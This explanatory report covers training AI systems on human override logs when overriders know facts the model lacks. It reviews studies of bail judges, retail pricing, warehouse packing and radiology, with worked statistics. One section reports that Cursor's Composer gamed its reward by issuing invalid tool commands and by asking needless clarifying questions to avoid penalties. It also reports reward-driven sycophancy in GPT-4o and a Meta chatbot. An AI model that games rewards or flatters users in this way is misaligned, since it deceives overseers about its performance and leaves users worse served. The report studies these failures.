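# Training on human override logs when the overrider knew things the model could not

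## What is an override log, and why train on it?

An override log is a record of how people respond to an AI system's suggestions. Hospitals, retailers and software firms use systems that propose an action and let a person accept, change or reject it. Changing or rejecting the proposal is an override. Developers can use overrides as corrections when training the next version of the model, because each one records what someone who knows the job did instead. But that person may have acted on information the system never received, in which case the training data contain the new answer without the fact that prompted it.

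Take a hospital system that suggests when patients are ready to go home. It processes the record of a 78-year-old who came in with pneumonia, and suggests discharge today. The nurse keeps the patient another night, because the patient mentioned over breakfast that nobody is at home until tomorrow. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs the model saw | Age 78; pneumonia, day 4; temperature and oxygen normal for 24 hours; walks unaided |
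| Suggestion | Discharge today |
| Human response | Rejected |
| Final action | Keep overnight |
| Outcome | No readmission within 30 days (many logs leave this blank) |
| Reason | **Missing**: the patient said that nobody is at home |

The remark over breakfast is private information: a fact that the overrider used, that the model did not receive and that the log usually does not contain. This one would have been easy to type in. Others are harder to put into a field, such as an impression that the patient seems more muddled than yesterday. (Whether the nurse was right to keep the patient is a separate matter.)

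An empty home also affects how the patient fares after discharge, since nobody is there to notice a fall or a returning fever. It is therefore a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the human's decision and the outcome. Not all private information is a confounder. If the nurse had kept the patient because the hospital's transport had stopped for the day, that reason would also be missing from the log, but it would have little to do with the patient's health.

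Different problems arise when the human sees less than the model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that training on feedback from such a person can favour systems that hide their errors.

### From log to training signal

The same log can be used in quite different training methods. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them for language models when users edit the models' drafts. Here x stands for the inputs, y for the system's suggestion and y′ for the human's replacement, which equals y if the human accepts the suggestion. In the discharge case, y is "discharge today" and y′ is "keep overnight".

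Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, treats y′ as the right answer. Training adjusts the model π to maximise the average of log π(y′ | x), which makes the human's recorded choices as probable as possible given the inputs. After enough entries like the one above, the model will suggest another night for patients with similar records.

Preference learning makes a weaker assumption. A user may stop editing once a draft is good enough, so y′ need not be the best answer, but the edit does suggest that y′ beats y. One common method, direct preference optimisation, maximises the average of

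log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ),

where π₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training penalises departures from π₀. The expression grows when the model raises the probability of the human's version, relative to where it started, by more than it raises that of its own rejected suggestion.

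The last method turns the human's response into a number. For edited text, Misra and colleagues use the edit distance between y and y′, which is zero when the user changes nothing. They fit a second model to predict that distance from x and y, then train the first model to produce suggestions with a low predicted distance. A reward can also come from a click, a thumbs-down or an irritated reply. These reactions carry less information than an edit because they show approval or displeasure without supplying a better answer.

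Misra and colleagues show that each method has its own weaknesses depending on the users and the data. In tests with simulated users, a procedure that trains several models and then picks among them by live edit cost did better than any single method. More important here, the model's output depends on x in all the formulas, and x does not include what the patient said at breakfast. The theory describes the human's edit as a random draw from a distribution that depends only on x and y, so an override based on private information appears as chance variation among cases that look alike.

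### Why developers want the data

Override logs are appealing partly because they cost less to collect. Companies pay annotators to compare answers to questions the annotators never asked, whereas people already edit drafts all day because they need the result. The logs also capture how people actually work. When GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, built a model to predict a programmer's next edit, it first trained on finished code changes submitted for review. The model was overcautious and performed worse than an ordinary language model, because finished changes contain no abandoned attempts and almost no examples of moments when the model should suggest nothing. GitHub then trained on recordings of volunteers at work, later added an AI grader, and used acceptance rates from live tests to decide which version to release.

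Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, goes further and trains on users' responses directly. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, predicting a programmer's next change and suggesting it for the programmer to accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* gives a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does better to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

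The training method needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the gain came from dropping suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That is still useful, and fairly unsurprising for this kind of data. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that even a very good model sometimes lacks the information needed to predict the programmer's next move. Rejections can teach the model to make no suggestion in such cases, but they can't teach it what the programmer had in mind.

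In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described how Cursor uses the same approach for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. The company converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from user sessions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These improvements are modest, but the persistence of an edit is more informative than a click, because an edit that stays in the code has held up to some use.

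Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. This second case is a problem for anyone who wants a model to ask when it lacks information. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but a reward built from users' reactions encouraged them as a way to avoid penalties.

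### Reactions as rewards, beyond code editors

Chatbot companies have done something similar with even cruder feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart emoji, the "Love" reaction, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. They then used the prediction as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on the heart signal raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised them by 28% but reduced helpfulness more. Pushed too far, the training produced a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" People tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so goodbyes went with the reaction and the chatbot learned to produce more of them.

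OpenAI had a more public failure with its update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), OpenAI said that the changes in the update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". It had made several changes at once and said only that each may have contributed, so the episode is weak evidence against the ratings in particular.

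The practice is spreading anyway. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from individual Copilot users for training unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts enterprise customers. The data GitHub lists resemble the fields of an override log: inputs sent to the model, surrounding code, suggestions the user accepted or modified, and thumbs ratings. GitHub does not list the reason for a rejection, though a chat message or code comment may contain one.

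### Edits, follow-ups and what training can see

Follow-up messages are more informative than clicks because users often say what was wrong, but they are also messy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of real chatbot conversations and found that in longer ones more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Some of the praise came from users who had just talked a model into answering a request it should have refused. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, and trained on the results. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

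One of their comparisons shows that a correction based on a particular fact can look like a worse answer to anyone who doesn't know that fact. An automatic scorer chose between two answers from the same stronger model, one rewritten in light of the user's complaint and one written from scratch. On one of the two collections, the rewritten answer won 48% of the time when the scorer could see the complaint, and only 19% when it could not.

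*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the follow-up differently. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The method runs the same model over its original answer again with the complaint added to the prompt, and compares each word's probability with and without the complaint. Training then discourages words that the complaint made less likely and encourages those it made more likely. This is called self-distillation, which means training a model to match its own predictions made with extra information. Training on about 14,000 real conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test from 83.9 to 85.0. A smaller model also improved on that test but did somewhat worse on hard mathematics and coding questions.

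The complaint here concerns privileged information, which is information available to a teacher or training procedure but not to the model when it is used. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a product trained partly with such information. If the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, the training procedure inserts a hint listing the available tools, uses the model's predictions with the hint as the teacher, and trains the model to move towards those predictions without the hint. The extra fact is on record there, but an overrider's private information often isn't recorded anywhere. The nurse left no comment that could be shown to a teacher. If the nurse had typed "nobody at home" into a comment box, a training procedure could have used it, even if the model would have no such comment for the next patient.

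*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) uses "privileged knowledge" for what this report calls private information, and gives a rare estimate of how common it may be in a real log. The researchers examined 30,000 patient encounters in which software drafted part of the medical note and a clinician edited the draft. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one clinical edit that the model's inputs did not support. One researcher checked 20 encounters by hand and judged 80% of the flags correct, which lowers the estimate to about 46% of notes (0.57 × 0.80). Because the check was so small, that figure could easily be off by ten points or more. It also includes edits that reflect a clinician's outside judgement or preference as well as outside information, so the share of notes with an edit based on private information in the strict sense is probably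 lower. We can't tell from the log alone how much lower.

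## Do people who override a model know something it does not?

Some people who override a model know something it does not, but an override alone is weak evidence that they do. A clinician who edits a drafted note may have learned something from the patient, or may just dislike the software's phrasing. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how a case turned out and how it would have turned out if the suggestion had been followed. They have more or less managed this in a bail court and an online fashion shop, and a study of a parcel warehouse adds a case where the reason for an override mattered less. The answers differ a good deal between workplaces and, in the court, between judges.

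### Bail judges

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see a risk report before deciding. The report scores two risks from 1 to 6: that the defendant will fail to appear in court, and that they will be arrested for a new crime. The algorithm recommends detention if the new-crime score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins. Judges can override the recommendation for any reason.

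In the working paper that preceded publication, Angelova and colleagues analyse 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

Bail suits this kind of study because the law gives the judges a single, measurable aim. They are supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest. In most jobs, an overrider could be pursuing a goal the algorithm does not account for, which makes it hard to say whether the override was right.

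Even so, comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges. A judge who releases 95% of defendants will see more misconduct than an algorithm that releases 84%, even if both rank defendants in the same order of risk. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They rank the defendants by risk score and have the algorithm release the lowest-risk ones first until it has released the same share as the judge.

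The harder problem is that judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would release, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved. This is a common problem with logged outcomes. Angelova and colleagues address it using the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, so all the judges face a similar mix of people. They take only the defendants below some risk cutoff, for example the 84.5% whom the algorithm would release. Some judges release nearly all of this group and others are stricter. The researchers plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, draw a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. That value estimates how much misconduct there would be if the whole group were released, as the algorithm would do with that cutoff.

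The estimated misconduct rate for this group is 13.8%. A judge who released 84.5% of all defendants and saw misconduct from 16% of those released would have done 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Repeating this with other cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate, up to 14.7% if everyone is released.

Without the random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. An ordinary override log, with no random assignment and many missing outcomes, would leave a developer with a similarly wide range.

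With it, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for releasing everybody. These results barely changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges cared mainly about serious crime.

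The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so these shares are more reliable than a list of good and bad judges. But luck doesn't explain all the variation between judges, because a judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

### What the better judges had

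Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group to find out what set the better ones apart. The stronger group included any judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was under 90%, which is a low bar. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

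The researchers then trained a model for each group of judges to predict that group's release decisions from the same inputs the algorithm uses. The two models produced almost the same misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. The stronger judges did better than the model trained on their decisions, so their advantage came from something outside the recorded inputs, which the model did not reproduce. A developer who trained only on the best judges' decisions would have gained almost nothing over training on the worst judges' decisions.

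The weaker judges, by contrast, did 3.5 points worse than the algorithm, but only about 0.7 points of that came from the predictable part of their behaviour. The rest came from erratic behaviour, which a model trained to imitate the judges would average out. Such a model can therefore make better decisions than the poor overrider it copies, though in this case it would still do worse than the algorithm.

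Most of what judges in this court know about a defendant is in the written report, because they usually decide before the hearing, which is by video link and tends to last under five minutes. The report gives them private information, meaning facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless or has a telephone, and a pretrial officer's notes on aggravating factors such as a threat to a victim. Compared with the stronger judges, the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone or with an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct well, and more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict it.

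The weaker judges also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score, while the stronger judges more often used supervision and conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger group put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less on race.

One result shows that an override can reflect something the algorithm didn't have and still be worthless. Defendants released before trial are occasionally arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime. After hearing such a case, the weaker judges became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges hardly changed. Across all judges, release rates fell after such a case with no detectable change in misconduct. In a log, these extra detentions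 look the same as detentions prompted by a fact about the defendant.

Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on causes suggestive, which seems right. Adding the unused items from the report to their imitation of the stronger judges improved it only modestly, and the estimate is imprecise. Some judges fairly clearly had useful private information, but it is much less clear what most of that information was.

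### Price cuts at Zalando

A retailer can test its managers' price changes by ignoring some of them at random, whereas researchers would not be allowed to test judges by jailing people at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two such pricing experiments at Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers.

Zalando's software forecasts the weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. It then picks the discount, between 0% and 70%, that should bring the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, each responsible for a category such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a lower price. They follow fashion closely and may notice a trend long before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the software can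 set a different one in each. At the time of the study, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and about 15% of revenue.

In the first experiment, the company ranked the managers' proposed price cuts by the difference in predicted profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. As a precaution, it tested only the worse-ranked half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the researchers blocked the overrides for a random part of these products without telling the managers. Where the overrides were blocked, prices were about a third higher, revenue was 60% lower and profit was 237% higher.

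Profit can go up while revenue collapses because a steep discount can sell a lot of clothes while earning almost nothing on each. The 237% is the change in profit divided by the size of the profit or loss that the overrides would have produced, so a swing from a loss of 100 to a profit of 137 would count as 237%. In one half of this sample, the overrides were making a loss.

The second experiment covered the whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries, or roughly five million product-country pairs. For 13 days it blocked every override in the treated group. Managers had obtained approval for overrides on about 7% of the pairs, and the results below are for those pairs only.

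| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse-ranked half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worse-ranked half | −21% | +10% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better-ranked half | −51% | −32% |

Blocking every override made no significant difference to profit, either for these products or for the whole assortment, because the average combined two different effects. Blocking the better-ranked overrides cost the company about a third of its profit on the products concerned, so those price cuts were clearly worthwhile. The worse-ranked ones look harmful again, but the estimated gain from blocking them was about 10%, with a standard error as large as the estimate. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample. That may be so, but the gap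 between this estimate and the earlier 237% for the same half of the ranking is a good reason not to treat the earlier figure as typical.

Both experiments were also short. Managers told the researchers that they often cut prices to clear stock that isn't selling, and two weeks is too short to see whether those cuts reduce leftover stock. If leftover stock is costly, the experiments make the managers' pricing decisions look worse than they were.

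The managers behind the good overrides didn't necessarily know something the system didn't. The ranking that separated good overrides from bad ones used the company's own forecasts and nothing that a manager had seen or heard. Huelden and colleagues suspect that the good overrides helped because managers can go beyond the limits that Zalando puts on its software, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. These limits guard against large mistakes when a forecast is uncertain. If so, a good override is often a price that the system would have favoured without the limits. The manager's judgement may still add some assurance that the forecast isn't wildly wrong. But if the limits are the main problem, relaxing them in selected cases would be a more direct remedy than training a model on the overrides. The experiments can't show whether the good overrides helped because they went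 beyond the limits or because the managers had a feel for fashion.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

The warehouse study is the most encouraging of the three for learning from overrides. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures slowed packing.

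The paper distinguishes two reasons workers deviate from the algorithm's packing instructions. In an "information" deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better way to pack. For example, a worker might notice that a padded coat squashes down to half its listed size. In a "complexity" deviation, the worker can't or won't follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because it requires fitting seven items together with no room to spare, and uses a bigger box instead.

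Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box. When the model predicted a switch, the new algorithm adjusted its instructions in advance. In a randomised field experiment on these targeted packages, the rate of switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. The drop in switching, about a fifth, is modest, but Alibaba achieved it by learning from the kind of record that was of little use in the bail court.

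The approach could work here because the cause of the behaviour was largely visible in the inputs. According to WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), an account from the business school where one of the researchers worked, the algorithm predicts which orders will confuse workers and assigns those orders a larger box. An order's complexity depends on the items in it, which are already in the system's data. The discharge record, by contrast, contains nothing from which a model could infer that this particular patient has nobody at home.

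The prediction was also useful whether or not the workers were right. If someone is going to fetch a bigger box anyway, suggesting it at the start saves time. A hospital gains much less from correctly predicting that a nurse will reject a suggestion, because it needs to know whether the patient should stay. At Alibaba, an unnecessarily large box wasted only some cardboard, and WashU Olin reports that the time saved was worth more than the extra material. Finally, the company measured the new algorithm's effect on packing time in a live experiment instead of assuming that each deviation was a correction.

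### A test for hidden knowledge

The bail and Zalando studies compare results with and without the human's override. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the human or the model should make the final decision, but it can miss knowledge that the human has and uses badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simple model in which the outcome is Y = X + U + noise. The algorithm is given a precise measurement of X. The expert sees both X and U, but registers only whether each is above or below average. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than this expert. But the expert's judgement still contains information about U that no algorithm trained on X alone could supply, so a combination of the two might be more accurate than either.

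Their test looks for such knowledge without requiring the expert to beat any accuracy benchmark. If people know nothing relevant beyond the recorded inputs, then among cases with identical inputs it shouldn't matter which decision went with which case. In statistical terms, the human's decision and the outcome should be independent given the inputs. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
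2. Count how many of the human decisions in these pairs turned out to be wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two human decisions, so that each case gets the decision made for its twin. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled ones, the human was telling apart cases that look the same on paper.

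Suppose two patients have the same age, blood pressure and test results. The doctor admits the one who later needs emergency treatment and sends home the one who turns out to be fine. Swapping the decisions would have made both wrong. One such pair could be luck, but a long run of them would be very hard to explain unless the doctor had other information.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine inputs such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin to estimate how likely such a patient is to need treatment. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

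On accuracy alone, the doctors don't look impressive. They admitted 86% of the patients, including 99% of those who turned out to need it, but sent home only 24% of those who didn't. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 admitted 98% of the patients who needed it and sent home 33% of those who didn't.

The test, however, suggests that the doctors knew something the score did not. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made things worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. If the doctors had no extra knowledge, the chance of a result like this would be below one in a thousand. The extra knowledge could plausibly be about medication. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them and the patient's record may not mention them, while a doctor can ask the patient.

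This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score didn't, but not that they knew a lot. In the other 956 pairs, a swap made no difference because the two patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. The score also had only nine inputs. A model given the whole medical record would have some of the same facts as the doctors, and the test doesn't show how much they could add to it.

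That limits how directly a developer could use the test on an override log, because almost no two cases are identical when each has hundreds of inputs or a page of free text. Alur and colleagues suggest matching cases on the model's own prediction instead. Two patients whom the model rates at 8% risk would then be paired, and the test would show whether the human's decision adds information beyond that prediction.

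A harder problem is that decisions can change outcomes, a possibility Alur and colleagues say they leave out. If the nurse keeps a frail patient in hospital overnight and so prevents a fall at home, the log records only that the patient was fine. The nurse's best overrides could then look needless. The test is more convincing when the human only makes a prediction, or when somebody else decides what happens next.

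### Knowledge that changes nothing

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that finding hidden knowledge with a test like this isn't enough to justify consulting the human. Information has value for a decision only if it might change what somebody should do. A radiologist may have good reason to raise the probability of a disease from 2% to 6%, but if the right course is to do nothing at either probability, the patient is no better off.

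They measure this with a quantity called boundary regret, which is the loss from sticking with the model's choice after learning what the human knows. Let b be the model's probabilities for the possible states of the world, and a the action that looks best under b. After the human's information comes in, the probabilities become b′. Then

boundary regret = (expected reward of the best action under b′) − (expected reward of a under b′).

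Boundary regret is zero unless the new information has moved the probabilities across the boundary where another action becomes better than a.

The discharge case works as an example, with invented numbers. The hospital can discharge the patient or keep them overnight. Discharging someone who would be safe at home earns a reward of 1. Keeping someone who would have come to harm at home earns 5, since harm is much worse than a wasted bed, and either mistake earns 0. If p is the probability of harm at home, the expected reward is 1 − p for discharging and 5p for keeping. The two are equal at p = 1/6, or about 17%, so the hospital should keep anyone whose risk is higher.

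Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 10% without data on whether the patient lives alone. One in five similar patients lives alone, and their true risk is 30%. The risk for the others is 5%, so the average is 10%.

| Information | Risk of harm | Reward for discharging | Reward for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's inputs only | 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Nobody at home | 30% | 0.70 | 1.50 |
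| Somebody at home | 5% | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Without the nurse's information, the best action is to discharge the patient, which is the model's choice. If the nurse finds out that nobody is at home, keeping the patient becomes better, and discharging would lose 1.50 − 0.70 = 0.80. If somebody is at home, discharging is still best and the boundary regret is zero. Since nobody is at home one time in five, asking the nurse is worth 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 per patient on average.

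If the two kinds of correct decision are instead equally valuable, at 1 each, the hospital should keep a patient only if the risk is above 50%. The nurse knows as much as before, and that information still triples the estimated risk, from 10% to 30%, but discharging remains the better action in every row of the table. Boundary regret is therefore zero, and there is no point in asking the nurse.

Shah and colleagues proved that the average boundary regret always equals the value of consulting the human, and checked the proof by computer. The human's answer can raise or lower the probabilities, but averaged over the possible answers they don't change, and neither does the expected reward from any fixed action. The benefit of consulting the human therefore comes entirely from cases where the answer changes the action. This is an old result in decision theory, but using it to decide which cases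 a human should look at is new.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

To see how much the distinction matters in practice, Shah and colleagues combined an image classifier with five radiologists' judgements of 500 chest X-rays. Each radiologist had looked for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each pair, the researchers estimated the boundary regret and how much the radiologist's judgements improved the classifier's predictions. They did this under three sets of rewards, keeping the classifier, radiologists and X-rays the same.

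| More costly error | Treat as diseased above | Correlation of predictive gain with boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | +0.48 | 11% |
| Missed disease, five times worse | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| False alarm, five times worse | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

The last column covers the 10% of cases in which the reader and the classifier disagreed most. When false alarms and misses were equally bad, nearly all of these disagreements could change the decision, and readers' predictive gains tended to accompany useful changes of action. When false alarms were five times worse, 97% of these disagreements did not change the decision. There was no boundary regret in 18 of the 25 combinations, so the correlation in the bottom row is based on only the other seven. The classifier rarely gave probabilities near 5/6, and the readers' opinions seldom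 moved them that far.

The measure also helped to choose cases for review. Suppose a radiologist has time to look at one image in ten. When missed disease and false alarms were equally bad, choosing images by expected boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088 per image, while choosing them by how much the reader was likely to improve the prediction raised it by only 0.046. A much simpler rule, choosing the images on which the classifier was closest to the threshold, raised it by 0.074. When missed disease was the worse error, the simple rule was almost as good as boundary regret, and when false alarms were worse, no method gained much.

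The argument is hard to fault because it is a theorem, but how often it matters in practice is a separate question. Shah and colleagues say that the gap between knowledge and useful knowledge is widest in high-stakes work where one kind of error is far worse than the other. In their own data, the gap is wide mainly when a false alarm is the worse error. When a missed disease is worse, which better fits most screening, about 72% of the sharpest disagreements still had some decision value, and reviewing the right images still helped. The study also defined the correct answer for each image as the majority view of the other four radiologists, so a reader who spotted something the rest had missed would have counted as wrong.

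Boundary regret also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that go into it. In one set of simulations, the researchers shifted the log-odds of the human-informed estimate by 1, an error that would turn a 50% estimate into 27% or 73%. The method then reported some decision value in 23% to 40% of cases that had none.

Every override changes the action, so whatever the human knew was enough to cross their own threshold, but it may not have been enough to cross the organisation's. A nurse who can't bear to send anyone home to a possible fall might keep a patient whose risk has risen from 5% to 8% because the lift in the patient's building is broken. The broken lift does affect the patient's safety, and the model didn't have that information. But with the 17% threshold from the first version of the example, the patient should still have gone home.

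## What does a model learn from copying overrides whose reasons it cannot see?

A model that copies such overrides learns how often people take each action in cases that look alike, but not which action each case calls for. The nurse with the broken lift had private information but was too cautious in using it. To separate missing information from bad judgement, we assume from here on that the overrider is always right. Copying still leads to mistakes, and simple mathematics shows how much harm they do.

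### Averaging over the missing fact

Let x again stand for the inputs, u for the private fact and a for the action the human takes. The human expert follows a rule π_E(a | x, u), which gives the probability of each action given x and u. The model can only learn a rule π(a | x). Imitation minimises the average of −log π(a | x), the log loss.

Now take all the records that share the same x. The private fact varies among them, so action a turns up with frequency

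π̄(a | x) = Σ_u p(u | x) π_E(a | x, u).

This is the expert's rule averaged over the private facts that are compatible with x. The average log loss on these records splits into two parts:

−Σ_a π̄(a | x) log π(a | x) = H(π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ π).

H(π̄) is the entropy of the averaged rule, which measures how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows only x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the averaged ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Training can reduce only the KL term, so the best possible imitator is π̄.

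Some of the entropy may come from the expert acting inconsistently even when x and u stay the same. The rest is the conditional mutual information I(A; U | X), which measures how much knowing u would improve a prediction of the action made from x. If the expert is consistent, this accounts for all of the remaining loss. A larger network or longer training can't lower it, because neither changes what x contains.

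### The discharge case in numbers

Suppose many patients at a hospital have records identical to that of the 78-year-old with pneumonia. The system suggests discharge for all of them. One in five has nobody at home, and for simplicity, exactly those patients need another night. The nurse finds out who they are, keeps them and sends everyone else home.

The best imitator gives each of these patients a 20% probability of "keep" and an 80% probability of "discharge". Its log loss is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.72 bits per patient. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so someone who has only the record is nearly three-quarters as uncertain about the nurse's decision as about a coin toss.

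The error rate depends on how the system turns these probabilities into a suggestion. If it always picks the more probable action, it discharges everyone, which is wrong for 20% of patients. If it samples, as chatbots usually do when choosing words, it discharges 80% of the patients who should stay and keeps 20% of those who could go. Each mistake affects 16% of all patients, for a total error rate of 32%.

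Training can therefore make the decisions less accurate while the loss improves. If the model started with a 1% probability of "keep" for these patients, its log loss on the nurse's decisions would be 1.34 bits, and sampling from it would give the wrong answer for 20.6% of patients. Training on the overrides would lower the loss to 0.72 bits but raise the error rate to 32%.

Error rates count both mistakes equally, but they aren't equally bad. Suppose a wrong discharge does 10 units of harm and a needless night in hospital does 1.

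| Rule | Wrong discharges | Needless stays | Error rate | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Keep everyone | 0% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Copy the nurse's commonest action (discharge everyone) | 20% | 0% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Sample from the learned policy | 16% | 16% | 32% | 1.76 |

If you don't know which patients have company, the rule with the lowest expected loss is to keep everyone, even though this is wrong for four patients in five. The nurse does know, and so can safely send most of these patients home. An informed person's usual action can therefore be wrong for a decider who lacks the information.

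More generally, someone who can't find out whether a patient has anybody at home should keep the patient if the chance of nobody being there is above 1/11, or about 9%. A model that copies the most common action keeps a patient only when that chance is above 50%, so it gives the wrong answer between 9% and 50%. But if the harm of a wrong discharge were set below 4, discharging everyone would be the best uninformed rule, and copying the nurse's most common action would do no extra harm.

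The learned 20% is still useful. If the nurse is always right, it equals the share of these patients with nobody at home, and a developer who compared it with the 9% threshold would reach the right decision. The mistake is to use the nurse's frequencies as a policy. But the comparison works only if someone has judged how bad each kind of error is and the overriders are right, which most of the bail judges were not.

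### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "imitation gap" in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, where they proved the averaging result for agents that learn a task by copying a better-informed teacher. They used the term for the mismatch between the teacher's behaviour and the best available copy. Later work often measures the gap as lost performance, a more practical quantity.

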